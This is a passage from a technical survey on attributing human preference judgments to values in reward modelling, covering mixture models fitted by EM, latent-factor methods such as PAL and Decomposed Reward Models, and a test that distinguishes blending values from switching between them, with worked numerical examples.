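In the story example, someone judging by honesty alone would pick P with probability σ(2) = 0.88, compared with 0.27 for kindness alone and 0.62 for usefulness alone. If each value decides a third of all judgments, P wins with probability 0.59, the average of the three.

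To estimate the scores for honesty, a researcher would need to know which judgments honesty decided. But to work that out, they would need the scores. The expectation-maximization algorithm (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the weights and scores.
2. For each judgment, calculate the probability that each class produced it, given the current guess. These probabilities are called responsibilities. This is the expectation step.
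3. Set each class's weight to its average responsibility over all judgments. Then refit its scores on the whole dataset, counting each judgment in proportion to the class's responsibility for it. This is the maximization step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If L_c is the probability that class c would make the observed choice, the responsibility of class c is

γ_c = α_c L_c / Σ_k α_k L_k.

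With equal weights, honesty's responsibility for a choice of P is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27 + 0.62), or about 0.50.

Suppose 100 people compare P and Q, all weighing the three values as in the story, and 82 pick P. A researcher fits a mixture model to their choices, keeping the scores fixed for simplicity.

| | Honesty | Kindness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
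| Probability of picking P | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Responsibility for a choice of P | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Responsibility for a choice of Q | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| New weight after one round | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The new weights raise the predicted share for P from 59% to 65%, and further rounds bring it closer to 82%. Meanwhile the weight on kindness keeps falling, and is below 0.05 after nine rounds. A researcher might conclude that kindness hardly ever matters to these people, although it counted against P in all 100 judgments. (Other weights would also reproduce the 82%, and whether the classes found are real is a separate problem.)

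The 0.15 for kindness is still the probability that kindness was the sole cause of the choice, not its share in causing it. If P and Q had been equally kind, kindness would have had a responsibility of 0.25, because someone judging by kindness alone would have had to guess. If P had trailed by 3 on kindness, the figure would have been 0.03. So a value on which the two responses tie gets a higher responsibility than one that favors the rejected response.

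### Classes of people

The example above assigns a class to each judgment separately. Many methods instead assign a class to each person and assume that class produced all of that person's judgments. This gives the model much more evidence about each class. If one person compares ten pairs like the story pair and picks the equivalent of P every time, we multiply the ten probabilities for each value, and honesty's responsibility rises from 0.50 to 0.97.

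The assumption can also make a model confident for the wrong reason. Someone who weighs all three values might pick P eight times out of ten. The same calculation then gives honesty a probability of 0.61, usefulness 0.38 and kindness less than 0.002. A model limited to one class per person will assign this person to the honesty class and give kindness almost no probability, even though kindness affected every one of their choices.

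*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early application to chatbots. Its version of EM uses hard assignment, placing each person entirely in the class that best predicts all of that person's choices. It then retrains each class's reward model on the choices of the people assigned to that class. After EM, the method trains a chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever class it currently serves worst.

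Separating the groups matters because a single reward model tends to fit the majority's preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far a chatbot trained on one reward falls short of the best chatbot for a given group. The bound rises as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In one of their experiments, a single reward model trained on two equally large groups predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

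In the same set-up with two equal groups, EM placed every user in the correct group by the fourth round. But the researchers simulated the users by prompting GPT-4 to annotate with set preferences, so each user belonged to one group by design. The experiment shows that the method can recover such groups when they exist, but not how it would treat people who are torn between two values.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) introduces EM-DPO, which also looks for types of user but doesn't use reward models. It uses EM to discover the types and trains a separate chatbot for each.

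Grouping people also helps when each person has made only a few judgments. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between bias and variance. One reward model for everybody is biased because it ignores how people differ. A separate model for each person avoids this bias but is unreliable when trained on little data. A model for each cluster of similar people is a compromise.

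None of this is possible if the dataset doesn't record who made each judgment, and many datasets don't.

### Classes of judgments

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) attaches the hidden class to each preference pair, so it needs no record of who made the choice. The paper refers to "subpopulations", but its model allows two judgments by the same person to have different classes. The class weights depend on the prompt, so a request for a joke can put more weight on one class and a question about medicine on another.

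They use a theorem to justify having several classes. If people's choices come from a mixture of groups, and each group makes at least some minimum share of the judgments on every prompt, then any single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove. The lower bound on this error rises as the groups' average choice probabilities differ more.

For example, suppose half the judgments on the story pair come from people who care only about honesty, and half from people who care only about kindness. P wins 57% of the time. A single model does best by predicting 0.57 for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.68 (the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice). A model with access to the group each judgment came from would have an average loss of 0.47.

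But a mixture model that couldn't tell the groups apart would also predict 0.57 for this pair and have the same loss. The theorem shows that knowing the class helps, but a mixture model benefits only if something reveals the class. Shen and colleagues look for clues in the prompt, and in a later stage of training they add context such as the user's stated criterion.

They trained the mixture on two datasets with ratings on several dimensions, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. For each dimension, they labelled the higher-rated response "chosen", then pooled the pairs and left out any on which all dimensions agreed. After fitting the classes, they used 50 examples per dimension to teach the model which classes suit which contexts. The mixture's accuracy was 82% on one dataset and 78% on the other, compared with 66% and 76% for a single reward model.

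Each label came from one dimension, so single attribution was true by construction, as it was with the simulated users. Training also penalizes unequal class weights to keep one class from dominating, so the weights are not clean estimates of how often each class determines a judgment.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to rankings of more than two responses. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking response y is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the remaining responses. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

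In MoPLEx, each whole ranking belongs to one class. The researchers argue that short rankings contain too little information to separate the classes, so they lengthen each one by adding chatbot-written responses at the bottom. This placement is an approximation, though when they checked, over 81% of the added responses scored below the originals. They then run EM, with a shortcut that estimates most of the scores instead of computing them in full.

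Li and colleagues took UltraFeedback rankings made according to four criteria, hid the criteria, and tested whether each method could sort the rankings by criterion. The results give reason for caution about methods that use pairs.

| Method | Rankings sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 70.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% |

Guessing would get about 25% right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO, which were designed to find types of people, because the rankings in this test came without any record of who made them. Still, each ranking was based on a single criterion, and three of the four methods could barely identify it. The fourth, MoPLEx, got 29% wrong. A developer should therefore be cautious about using a fitted class to tell anyone that a particular judgment "came from honesty."

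### Mixed people, unmixed choices

Assigning each person to a single class rules out changes of mind. We could instead assign a class to each judgment separately, but that ignores what we know about the person. Mixed-membership models avoid both problems by giving each person shares in several classes and drawing one class for each judgment according to those shares.

The best-known examples are topic models, which researchers use to sort documents by subject. An article might be 70% politics and 30% sport, but each word in it comes from one topic. *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking* (2014) applies the same idea to preferences, with a person in place of the document and a comparison in place of the word. It assumes that the population shares a few underlying rankings and each person's comparisons draw on several of them. This allows people to be inconsistent, which a model with one ranking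 per person handles less naturally. The 2014 model's estimates also become accurate as the number of people grows, even if each person makes only a few comparisons.

Suppose an editor has shares of 0.6 in honesty, 0.1 in kindness and 0.3 in usefulness. Under the model, this editor picks P with probability 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.62, or about 0.74. If the editor picks P, the responsibilities are 0.71 for honesty, 0.04 for kindness and 0.25 for usefulness. The calculation is the same as before, except that the editor's own shares replace the weights for the whole population.

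In the model, kindness alone decides one in ten of this editor's choices and has no effect on the rest. The editor never weighs kindness against honesty, so it would be misleading to say that the editor gives kindness a weight of 10%.

Statisticians developed models of this kind for elections before anyone applied them to chatbots. In *Grade of membership model for rank data*, Gormley and Murphy (2009) modeled Irish voting, where people rank candidates in order of preference. "Grade of membership" is the degree to which a voter belongs to each of several voting blocs. For each preference on the ballot, the model draws a bloc according to the voter's grades, then a candidate according to that bloc's preferences, so a voter's first preference can come from one bloc and the second from another. They fitted the model to an opinion poll from the 1997 presidential campaign.

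Gormley and Murphy's later paper on the 2002 general election, *Mixed membership models for rank data* (2014), describes mixed membership as a mixture model at the level of the individual. In *A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data*, Wang, Matsueda and Erosheva (2015) used a similar model to study how Europeans rank policies on drugs, alcohol and AIDS. They fitted it with variational EM, which approximates responsibilities that are too hard to calculate exactly.

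The difference between a mixed voter and a mixed choice may not matter much for a ballot, because it's possible to forecast how votes transfer between candidates without knowing whether a voter was torn over the second preference. The difference matters more for a chatbot, whose developer wants to know whether a response that satisfied both values would be better.

The methods differ in what they assign to a class:

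| Method | What belongs to a class | How the method decides |
|---|---|---|
| MAPES | Each pair | Outright, from ratings |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Each person | Outright, from all the person's choices |
| EM-DPO | Each person | EM over types of user |
| MiCRo | Each pair | Probabilities that depend on the prompt |
| MoPLEx | Each ranking | Probabilities, then the most likely class |
| Grade of membership | Each choice within a ranking | Probabilities that depend on the person's shares |

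A method's name does not reliably show what kind of model it is. PAL, for instance, describes its model as a mixture, but the model combines several prototypes within each judgment, so it is a latent-factor model.

### What single attribution gains and loses

One advantage of single attribution is a clean training signal. An honesty expert that trains only on pairs with a large honesty gap does not have to separate honesty from other reasons people preferred a response. The control with random assignment suggests that this helps.

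Single attribution also makes a dataset easier to audit. A reviewer can list the pairs attributed to honesty, read a sample and object to particular ones. With a mixture, the reviewer can inspect each class's scores separately. Shen and colleagues suggest testing every class on safety data and switching off any that gives unusually high scores to responses people rejected. It would be harder to switch off part of a single model that had learned everything together.

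A mixture model can also require fewer parameters. If each person belongs to one of three classes, the model estimates one label per person, rather than the three numbers it would need if each person weighed three values. Mixed membership mostly loses this advantage because it also needs several shares for each person.

The main drawback is that, under the MAPES rule, a pair goes to a value only if the chosen response is better on that value. The expert on kindness would therefore get only pairs in which the kinder response won. The story pair, in which people gave up some kindness for more honesty, would go to the expert on honesty, which would not learn what they gave up. No expert would learn how much kindness people would give up for a given gain in honesty, which a developer needs to know when the two conflict.

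The later stages have to settle these trade-offs. In MAPES, the essential step is the final round of training, which uses data for all four values together. Without it, the merged 7-billion-parameter chatbot scored 35.70, lower than before any training. Single attribution can't fully explain this drop, because a plain average of the same four experts, with no further training, scored 46.36. Much of the drop must have come from the way Kim and Lee merged the experts.

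A mixture model loses less information, since every judgment counts partly towards every class. When P wins, the class for kindness gets 15% of a judgment in which the kinder response lost. But in the model, that 15% stands for the possibility that the person judges by kindness and chose the less kind response by chance. The model can't represent someone who noticed that P was cold, disliked that, and chose it anyway.

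How much this matters depends on how the developer collected the data. When Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, they had one criterion, so crediting each judgment to that criterion is probably close to correct. When they picked the more helpful and honest reply, crediting each choice to a single value is much harder to defend.

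## Latent-factor models: several values behind the same judgment

A latent-factor model can describe a reader who dislikes P's coldness and picks P anyway, because it adds up the effects of all the values before predicting the choice. The factors are "latent" when the model infers them from the data instead of taking them from ratings.

### Adding the values up

Let d_k be P's lead over Q on value k, which is negative if P trails, and let w_k be the weight a person gives that value. The additive model sets

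Pr(P preferred to Q) = σ(Σ_k w_k · d_k).

The contribution of value k is w_k · d_k. In the story example every weight is 1, so the contributions are the +2, −1 and +0.5 from earlier. The odds start even, and each contribution multiplies them, honesty by 7.4, kindness by 0.37 and usefulness by 1.65. This gives P odds of about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82.

A mixture model applies the logistic function to each value's contribution separately and averages the results, as though each value produced its own verdict. The additive model sums the contributions first and applies the logistic function once, so there is a single verdict, affected by every value with a non-zero contribution.

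People can give the same values different weights, and this can reverse the verdict:

| Weights on honesty, kindness, usefulness | Contributions | Total | Probability of picking P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +2, −1, +0.5 | +1.5 | 0.82 |
| 1, 3, 1 | +2, −3, +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1, −1, 1 | +2, +1, +0.5 | +3.5 | 0.97 |

The person in the second row also thinks honesty is good, but cares enough about kindness to prefer Q. The preference switches from P to Q when the weight on kindness exceeds 2.5. The person in the third row finds warmth irritating, so P's coldness counts in its favour.

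If a dataset has ratings of both responses on each value, a researcher can estimate the weights by ordinary logistic regression. Without ratings, the model has to learn the dimensions too. A common form gives person u the reward

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_{u,k} · φ_k(x, y),

where the scores φ_1 to φ_K are the same for everyone and only the weights are personal. A new person then adds just K numbers to estimate. Even these can be hard to pin down from a few judgments, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating them as exact. A contribution is not a probability, but we can still be unsure of its size.

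Many of these methods also require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Kindness can still count against P under this rule, because P scores lower on it, but the rule can't represent someone who dislikes warmth. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this limitation with 60 simulated users who often want opposite things. With one shared dimension, LoRe, a method that follows the rule, predicted 51% of choices, about the same as guessing. A version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe caught up when it had two dimensions, since one could be the reverse of the other.

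### Each person as a blend of prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this idea to AI models. It uses the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. The model places the options on a map, along with a point for what a person would like best, and the person tends to prefer whichever option is closer to that point.

PAL assumes that the population shares K prototypes, p_1 to p_K. Person i's ideal point is a convex combination of them, meaning a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1:

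a_i = Σ_k w_{i,k} · p_k.

The probability that this person prefers y to y′ is

h(‖f(y′) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(y) − f(a_i)‖²),

where f is a learned function that places responses (together with their prompts) and ideal points on the map, and h is any increasing function that equals one half at zero. A second version lets the prototypes depend on the prompt and compares angles instead of distances.

Suppose the map has one axis for honesty and one for kindness, with P at (2, 0) and Q at (0, 1). A "candid" prototype is at the same place as P, and a "gentle" prototype is at the same place as Q. The squared distance between them is 5, so the candid prototype favours P by 5 and the gentle one favours Q by 5. A person who is 70% candid and 30% gentle has an ideal point at (1.4, 0.3). The squared distances from there are 0.45 to P and 2.45 to Q, so P is ahead by 2. This is exactly 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5. Both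 prototypes contribute to the judgment, and the gentle one counts against the verdict. Someone who is 40% candid would favour Q by 1. (When f is a neural network that bends the map, every prototype still affects the judgment, but the contributions no longer add up so neatly.)

Chen and colleagues fit the model as follows:

1. Start with random prototypes and random weights for each person.
2. Take a batch of comparisons and calculate the ideal point of each person in it.
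3. Measure how far each ideal point is from the two responses.
4. Adjust the map, the prototypes and the weights so that the chosen responses move closer than the rejected ones.
5. Repeat until the results settle.

For a new person, the method keeps the map and prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights. It cannot represent a person whose ideal point lies outside the region between the prototypes.

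PAL's results depended on whether the data contained differences between people. In one test, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of images and simulated two groups who liked different filters. PAL predicted up to 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one set of preferences. On real judgments of Reddit summaries, it scored 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, it scored 70.0%, compared with 68.0% for a much larger model. But Chen and colleagues note that PAL can beat earlier models even with one prototype, so the higher score isn't evidence that it found different tastes.

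They suspect that the way developers collect data removes the differences. Strict rubrics tell people what to look for, and the summary project kept only labellers whose verdicts agreed well with the researchers'. In the Pick-a-Pic training data, different people gave conflicting labels to only 701 of the 12,487 pairs that more than one person judged. The explanation is plausible, though the flat results on summaries could also mean that PAL missed real differences. If the suspicion is right, factors fitted to such data will mostly reflect the criteria in the instructions, whatever the annotators value.

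### Finding factors in the differences between responses

PAL requires data on who made each judgment. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Decomposed Reward Models, which don't require this. The method starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. For each pair of responses, it subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can be used to score responses.

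To serve a new user, the method needs a few of that user's judgments. It calculates L_i, the average loss when component i alone predicts them, and gives the component the weight

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j).

The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the response's scores on all the components. The formula resembles the one for responsibilities in a mixture model, but its purpose here is to combine all the components in every prediction.

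Luo and colleagues argue that ordinary reward modelling also tends towards a principal component. They call the link approximate, but their derivation does not support even that. It assumes that the differences average to zero and approximates 1 − σ(t) as 1/2 + ct for small t. For the logistic function, c is −1/4, and with a negative c their final equation has no solution except a preference vector of zero. A simpler reason to doubt the link is that PCA depends on how widely the differences spread, and swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a pair reverses a difference without changing its size. Apart from a shift in the average, random labels would therefore give the same components. The components describe how responses differ, and the new user's judgments are needed to determine which differences matter.

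The method still predicts well. The researchers tested it on RewardBench, using 15 example judgments per category, and on a set of questions about qualities such as humour and scientific rigour, using 5 per category. They also tried random directions in place of the principal components. The table gives the better of two random versions.

| Test and size of reward model | One trained score | Random directions | Principal components |
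|---|---|---|---|
| Specific qualities, 2 billion parameters | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RewardBench, 2 billion | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Specific qualities, 8 billion | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

For the smaller model, random directions provide about 70% of the gain, so much of the benefit comes from having many directions and a few examples of what the user wants, which the single trained score did not get. The principal components add a smaller but consistent improvement.

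Some components seem to specialise. In the smaller model, one component predicted 96% of the judgments about humour, while the single trained score predicted 69%. But that component was chosen as the best of 100 on the same test questions, so the figure is higher than it would be on new questions. The researchers did not examine the components by hand to see what each one measures.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to simulated driving and robotics. No large pretrained model of robot behaviour exists to supply embeddings, so the paper's method, P3L, learns its own from recordings of the tasks. It then applies PCA to the differences between preferred and rejected recordings. It keeps both directions of each component because one user may want what another wants to avoid. It sets a new user's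 weights with the same formula Luo and colleagues use.

P3L can learn from pooled judgments without annotators' identities. A second version uses the identities to learn better embeddings. Kalra and colleagues compared both versions with a single reward model and with variational preference learning (VPL), a 2024 method that requires identities.

| Simulated task | Single reward model | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
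|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching for one of four goals | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot, four possible chores | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

Predicting a user's judgments was easier than acting on them. The kitchen robot trained on the inferred rewards completed the user's preferred chore 66% of the time with user identities but only 5% without them. Developers also have to choose the number of components in advance.

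Each simulated user in these experiments wanted exactly one thing, such as an open microwave or a moved kettle. The results show that an additive model can recover each user's single goal from a group whose goals differ, but not that it can correctly divide a judgment among several values when one person's values conflict.

### Factors with names

The components in both methods are directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows what most of these directions mean. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, tries to find factors that people can understand, in three steps.

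The first step is to learn how responses differ, without using the labels. The researchers subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the result. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a list of features, most of which must be zero. They allow 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any pair. The features are signed, so the sign of a feature such as "uses emojis" shows which response it describes.

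In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if this model's answers correlate with the feature's actual values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. Only 4.9 passed when the researchers used principal components instead. This gives a reason to doubt that the components in Decomposed Reward Models correspond to recognisable preferences.

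The third step brings in the labels. For each feature j, the researchers fit a logistic regression

Pr(first response wins) = σ(α + β_j · z_j + γ · ℓ),

where z_j is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, and α, β_j and γ are numbers to estimate. Controlling for length matters because annotators often prefer longer answers.

The researchers also used the additive model, which predicts choices from all the features at once, to see how much the features capture together. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case in which the first response won higher than one in which it lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and a black-box reward model scored 0.766, so a few readable features per pair achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.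 That share varies from 93% on LMArena to 30% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so in some datasets the named factors don't capture most of what is predictable in people's judgments.

About 60% of annotators' own explanations matched at least one active feature, well above the rate for inactive features. But the researchers told the model that judged the matches to ignore direction, so if an annotator praised a response for discussing AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. The test therefore gives some evidence that the features were relevant to the choice, but it does not check whether each one counted for or against it.

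LMArena users penalise refusals, while Anthropic's annotators penalise compliance with violent or illegal requests, which shows why the sign of a feature's effect matters. Anthropic's annotators also marked down responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, by 14 points. An evasive refusal of a violent request would therefore gain on one feature and lose on another, and attributing the verdict to only one of them would hide the other's effect.

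These estimates can't be added together, however, because each comes from its own regression. If two features often occur together, the estimate for each includes part of the other feature's effect. Measuring how much each feature contributed to a particular judgment requires a regression that includes all the features.

### How much do personal weights matter?

Movva and colleagues also estimate how weights vary between people, using the Community Alignment dataset that Zhang and colleagues released. They assume that the annotators' weights on each feature follow a bell curve and estimate its mean and standard deviation. For the feature that measures preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists, the mean is −0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.42. Most people prefer lists, but 18% lean toward paragraphs. No other feature has a standard deviation above 0.22.

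Giving each person their own weight on this one feature raised AUC by up to 1.1 points after 16 conversations per person. The researchers deliberately chose a feature of style, arguing that adapting to someone's taste in formatting poses little risk, whereas adapting to their politics could leave them in an echo chamber.

Eldagla and colleagues find an even smaller effect from personal weights. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, then check how much accuracy changes when they set all the deviations to zero. In Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per person, accuracy changes by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. Restricting the analysis to people with over 200 pairs doesn't change the result. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in 75 countries, a person's own weights predict their choices no better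 than a stranger's weights do.

The method can find personal differences when they are large. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could still have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings encode differently. This may explain why their result differs from that of Movva and colleagues, who looked for variation in one named feature instead of in every direction at once. Both results suggest that personal weights add little to the prediction of choices in the data available so far.

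This is a problem for personalization but not for shared attribution. Even if everyone who compared P and Q gave the three values the same weights, kindness would still have counted against P in every judgment.

### Features and values

Many of the factors these models find are features of a response, such as bulleted lists, rather than values like honesty. But a feature can matter because it serves a value. One annotator in Community Alignment explained that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route" on a bike tour. For this person, the list contributed to usefulness. Someone else might like lists because they look thorough. Attributing a judgment to features therefore leaves open which values are behind it, because the same feature may serve different values for different people.

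*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) models preferences using the reasons behind them. It gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student liked the small classes, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model doesn't include this common-sense assumption. The paper's method asks a language model for reasons to choose each option, condenses these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and finds the direction in embedding space that corresponds to each. For moral dilemmas, the dimensions include moral integrity, social harmony and privacy, which are much closer to values than formatting is.

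In the test, about 900 people made 20 choices each. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones raised accuracy by 8.1 points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as principal components, so using readable factors did not make predictions worse.

When some participants could confirm or remove each of the model's inferences as they went along, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points for moral dilemmas but did not improve for films. The participants who judged films still preferred the summaries of their tastes that used their corrections. People may therefore endorse an account of their values even when it explains their choices no better than the alternative.

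In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) express the factors in words from the start. They ask a language model to propose principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They merge similar principles, determine which output each principle favors in every pair, and keep the principles that best match the labels. Several principles can apply to the same judgment and favor different outputs. But Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the final list loses information and that another list might explain the same data equally well.

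The names given to factors can also be unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret what people share by comparing it with directions for named concepts, each obtained from texts that a language model had written to illustrate the concept. Changing the model that wrote the texts moved the directions by more than the similarities the researchers were trying to measure. A label such as "honesty" on a factor should therefore be treated as a hypothesis and checked against examples.

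### Correlation and cause

Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features cause people's choices. A feature may predict a choice only because it accompanies something else people care about.

Suppose that in every pair in a dataset, the more honest response is also colder, and its lead on honesty is always twice its deficit on kindness, as with P and Q. Leaving usefulness aside, consider three people:

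| Weight on honesty | Weight on kindness | Total for a pair like P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Of three people, one weighs both honesty and kindness, one cares only about honesty, and one only dislikes warmth. On every pair, all three would choose each option with the same probability, so more pairs of this kind would not help tell them apart. A regression on kindness alone would give all three a negative weight, although the first person likes kindness.

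*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated robot tasks. Standard methods improved only slightly with more comparisons, because the extra data reinforced their reliance on misleading features. The paper's method uses people's stated reasons to separate the features that mattered from those that merely accompanied them, and it worked even when 75% of the reasons were missing. Stated reasons don't always reflect what influenced someone, so it would be safer to vary the responses as well. A developer could write a version of P that is equally honest but warmer, and see whether people prefer it.

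For some purposes, it doesn't matter why annotators preferred a response, because a reward model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not annotators cared about it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9%, and did about as well as before on other tests. This is good evidence that those pairs were teaching the model to penalise refusals, but it doesn't show why users voted against them.

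### Vetoes and interactions

An additive model does not represent a veto well, as the home-address case showed. If people always reject responses that reveal an address, the fit keeps improving as the weight on privacy grows, so no weight is best. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, which keeps the weight finite, but its size then depends more on the penalty than on how much people value privacy. It would be better to record the veto as a separate rule and fit the weights to the remaining judgments.

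Interactions between values are also a problem, as Kagan's objection to adding up moral factors suggests. In the earlier example, warmth adds 2 points to an honest response, so people would choose the warmer version 88% of the time. Warmth adds nothing to a dishonest response, so people would choose the warmer version only half the time. In both pairs, the responses differ by the same amount in warmth and are equally honest, so a model that uses only differences in honesty and warmth has to give both pairs the same probability.

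The usual fix is to add a feature for the combination, "honest and warm", and calculate it for each response before subtracting. The model is then additive again, with three features instead of two. This works if researchers know which combinations to include, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 496 with 32 features.

The ideal point model can also represent a preference for a moderate amount of a value, which a simple weighted sum misses. If more warmth always adds to the score, the warmest response wins whenever the other values are equal. An ideal point model can represent a person who wants some warmth but finds a gushing reply worse than a friendly one.

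Weights may also depend on the prompt, as when a writer asks for blunt criticism. Movva and colleagues tested this by letting a model combine information about the prompt and the response. On average, AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, but in Anthropic's data it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Their named features explained that dataset least well, and the simple sum may have fallen short there partly because the same feature is welcome in one conversation and unwelcome in another.

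## When data can tell blending from switching

Someone with several values might weigh them together in each judgment (blending), or judge by a single value each time, with that value changing from one occasion to the next (switching). Shared attribution fits blending and single attribution fits switching. To tell blending from switching, a developer needs data for which they predict different choices, but for much preference data they predict the same ones.

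### Two formulas and three responses

With leads d_k and weights w_k as before, but with the weights summing to 1, the probability of picking the first response is

Blending: σ(Σ_k w_k · d_k)

Switching: Σ_k w_k · σ(d_k)

Blending is the additive model from the last section, and switching is a mixture model with one class for each value.

Suppose honesty and kindness each have a weight of one half, and a person compares three responses. X scores 4 on honesty and 0 on kindness, Y scores 0 and 4, and Z scores 3 and 3.

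X leads Y by 4 on honesty and trails by 4 on kindness. Under blending, these differences cancel, so the person picks X with probability σ(0) = 0.50. Under switching, the person picks X with probability σ(4) = 0.98 when judging by honesty and σ(−4) = 0.02 when judging by kindness, which also averages 0.50.

When Z meets X, it trails by 1 on honesty and leads by 3 on kindness. Under blending, the total is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the person picks Z with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Under switching, the probability is the average of σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(3) = 0.95, which is 0.61.

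When all three are offered, the Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of choosing each. Under blending, the scores are 2, 2 and 3, so the probability of choosing Z is e³ / (e² + e² + e³) = 0.58. Under switching, it is e³ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e³) = 0.27, whether honesty or kindness determines the choice.

| Choice | Blending | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 50% | 50% |
| Z over X | 73% | 61% |
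| Z from all three | 58% | 27% |

Z does well with a blender because it is good on both values. A switcher always ranks Z second, behind X when judging by honesty and behind Y when judging by kindness.

The gap between 73% and 61% is not enough to tell blending from switching, because a blender who chooses more erratically, with weights of 0.225 instead of 0.5, would also pick Z over X 61% of the time. A researcher therefore has to know how consistently people choose. One way to measure this is with a pair on which the values agree. If one response scores 3 on both values and another scores 2 on both, the blending and switching formulas give the same probability, so people's choices show how large the weights are.

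Having people choose among all three responses doesn't require this calibration. If Z beats X and Y 61% of the time each, a Plackett-Luce model with one score per response predicts that people will pick Z from the three 44% of the time. Under switching, they pick Z 27% of the time and X and Y 37% each, so the response that wins both pairwise comparisons is picked least often.

### A test that uses only pairs

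Another response, W, scores 5 on honesty and 0 on kindness, so it is X with slightly more honesty. Under either formula, people pick W over X 62% of the time. They also pick W over Y 62% of the time under blending, but only 51% of the time under switching, because the extra honesty doesn't help when people judge by kindness.

The switching figures violate strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if people pick W over X at least half the time, and X over Y at least half the time, they pick W over Y at least as often as the higher of those two rates. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition.

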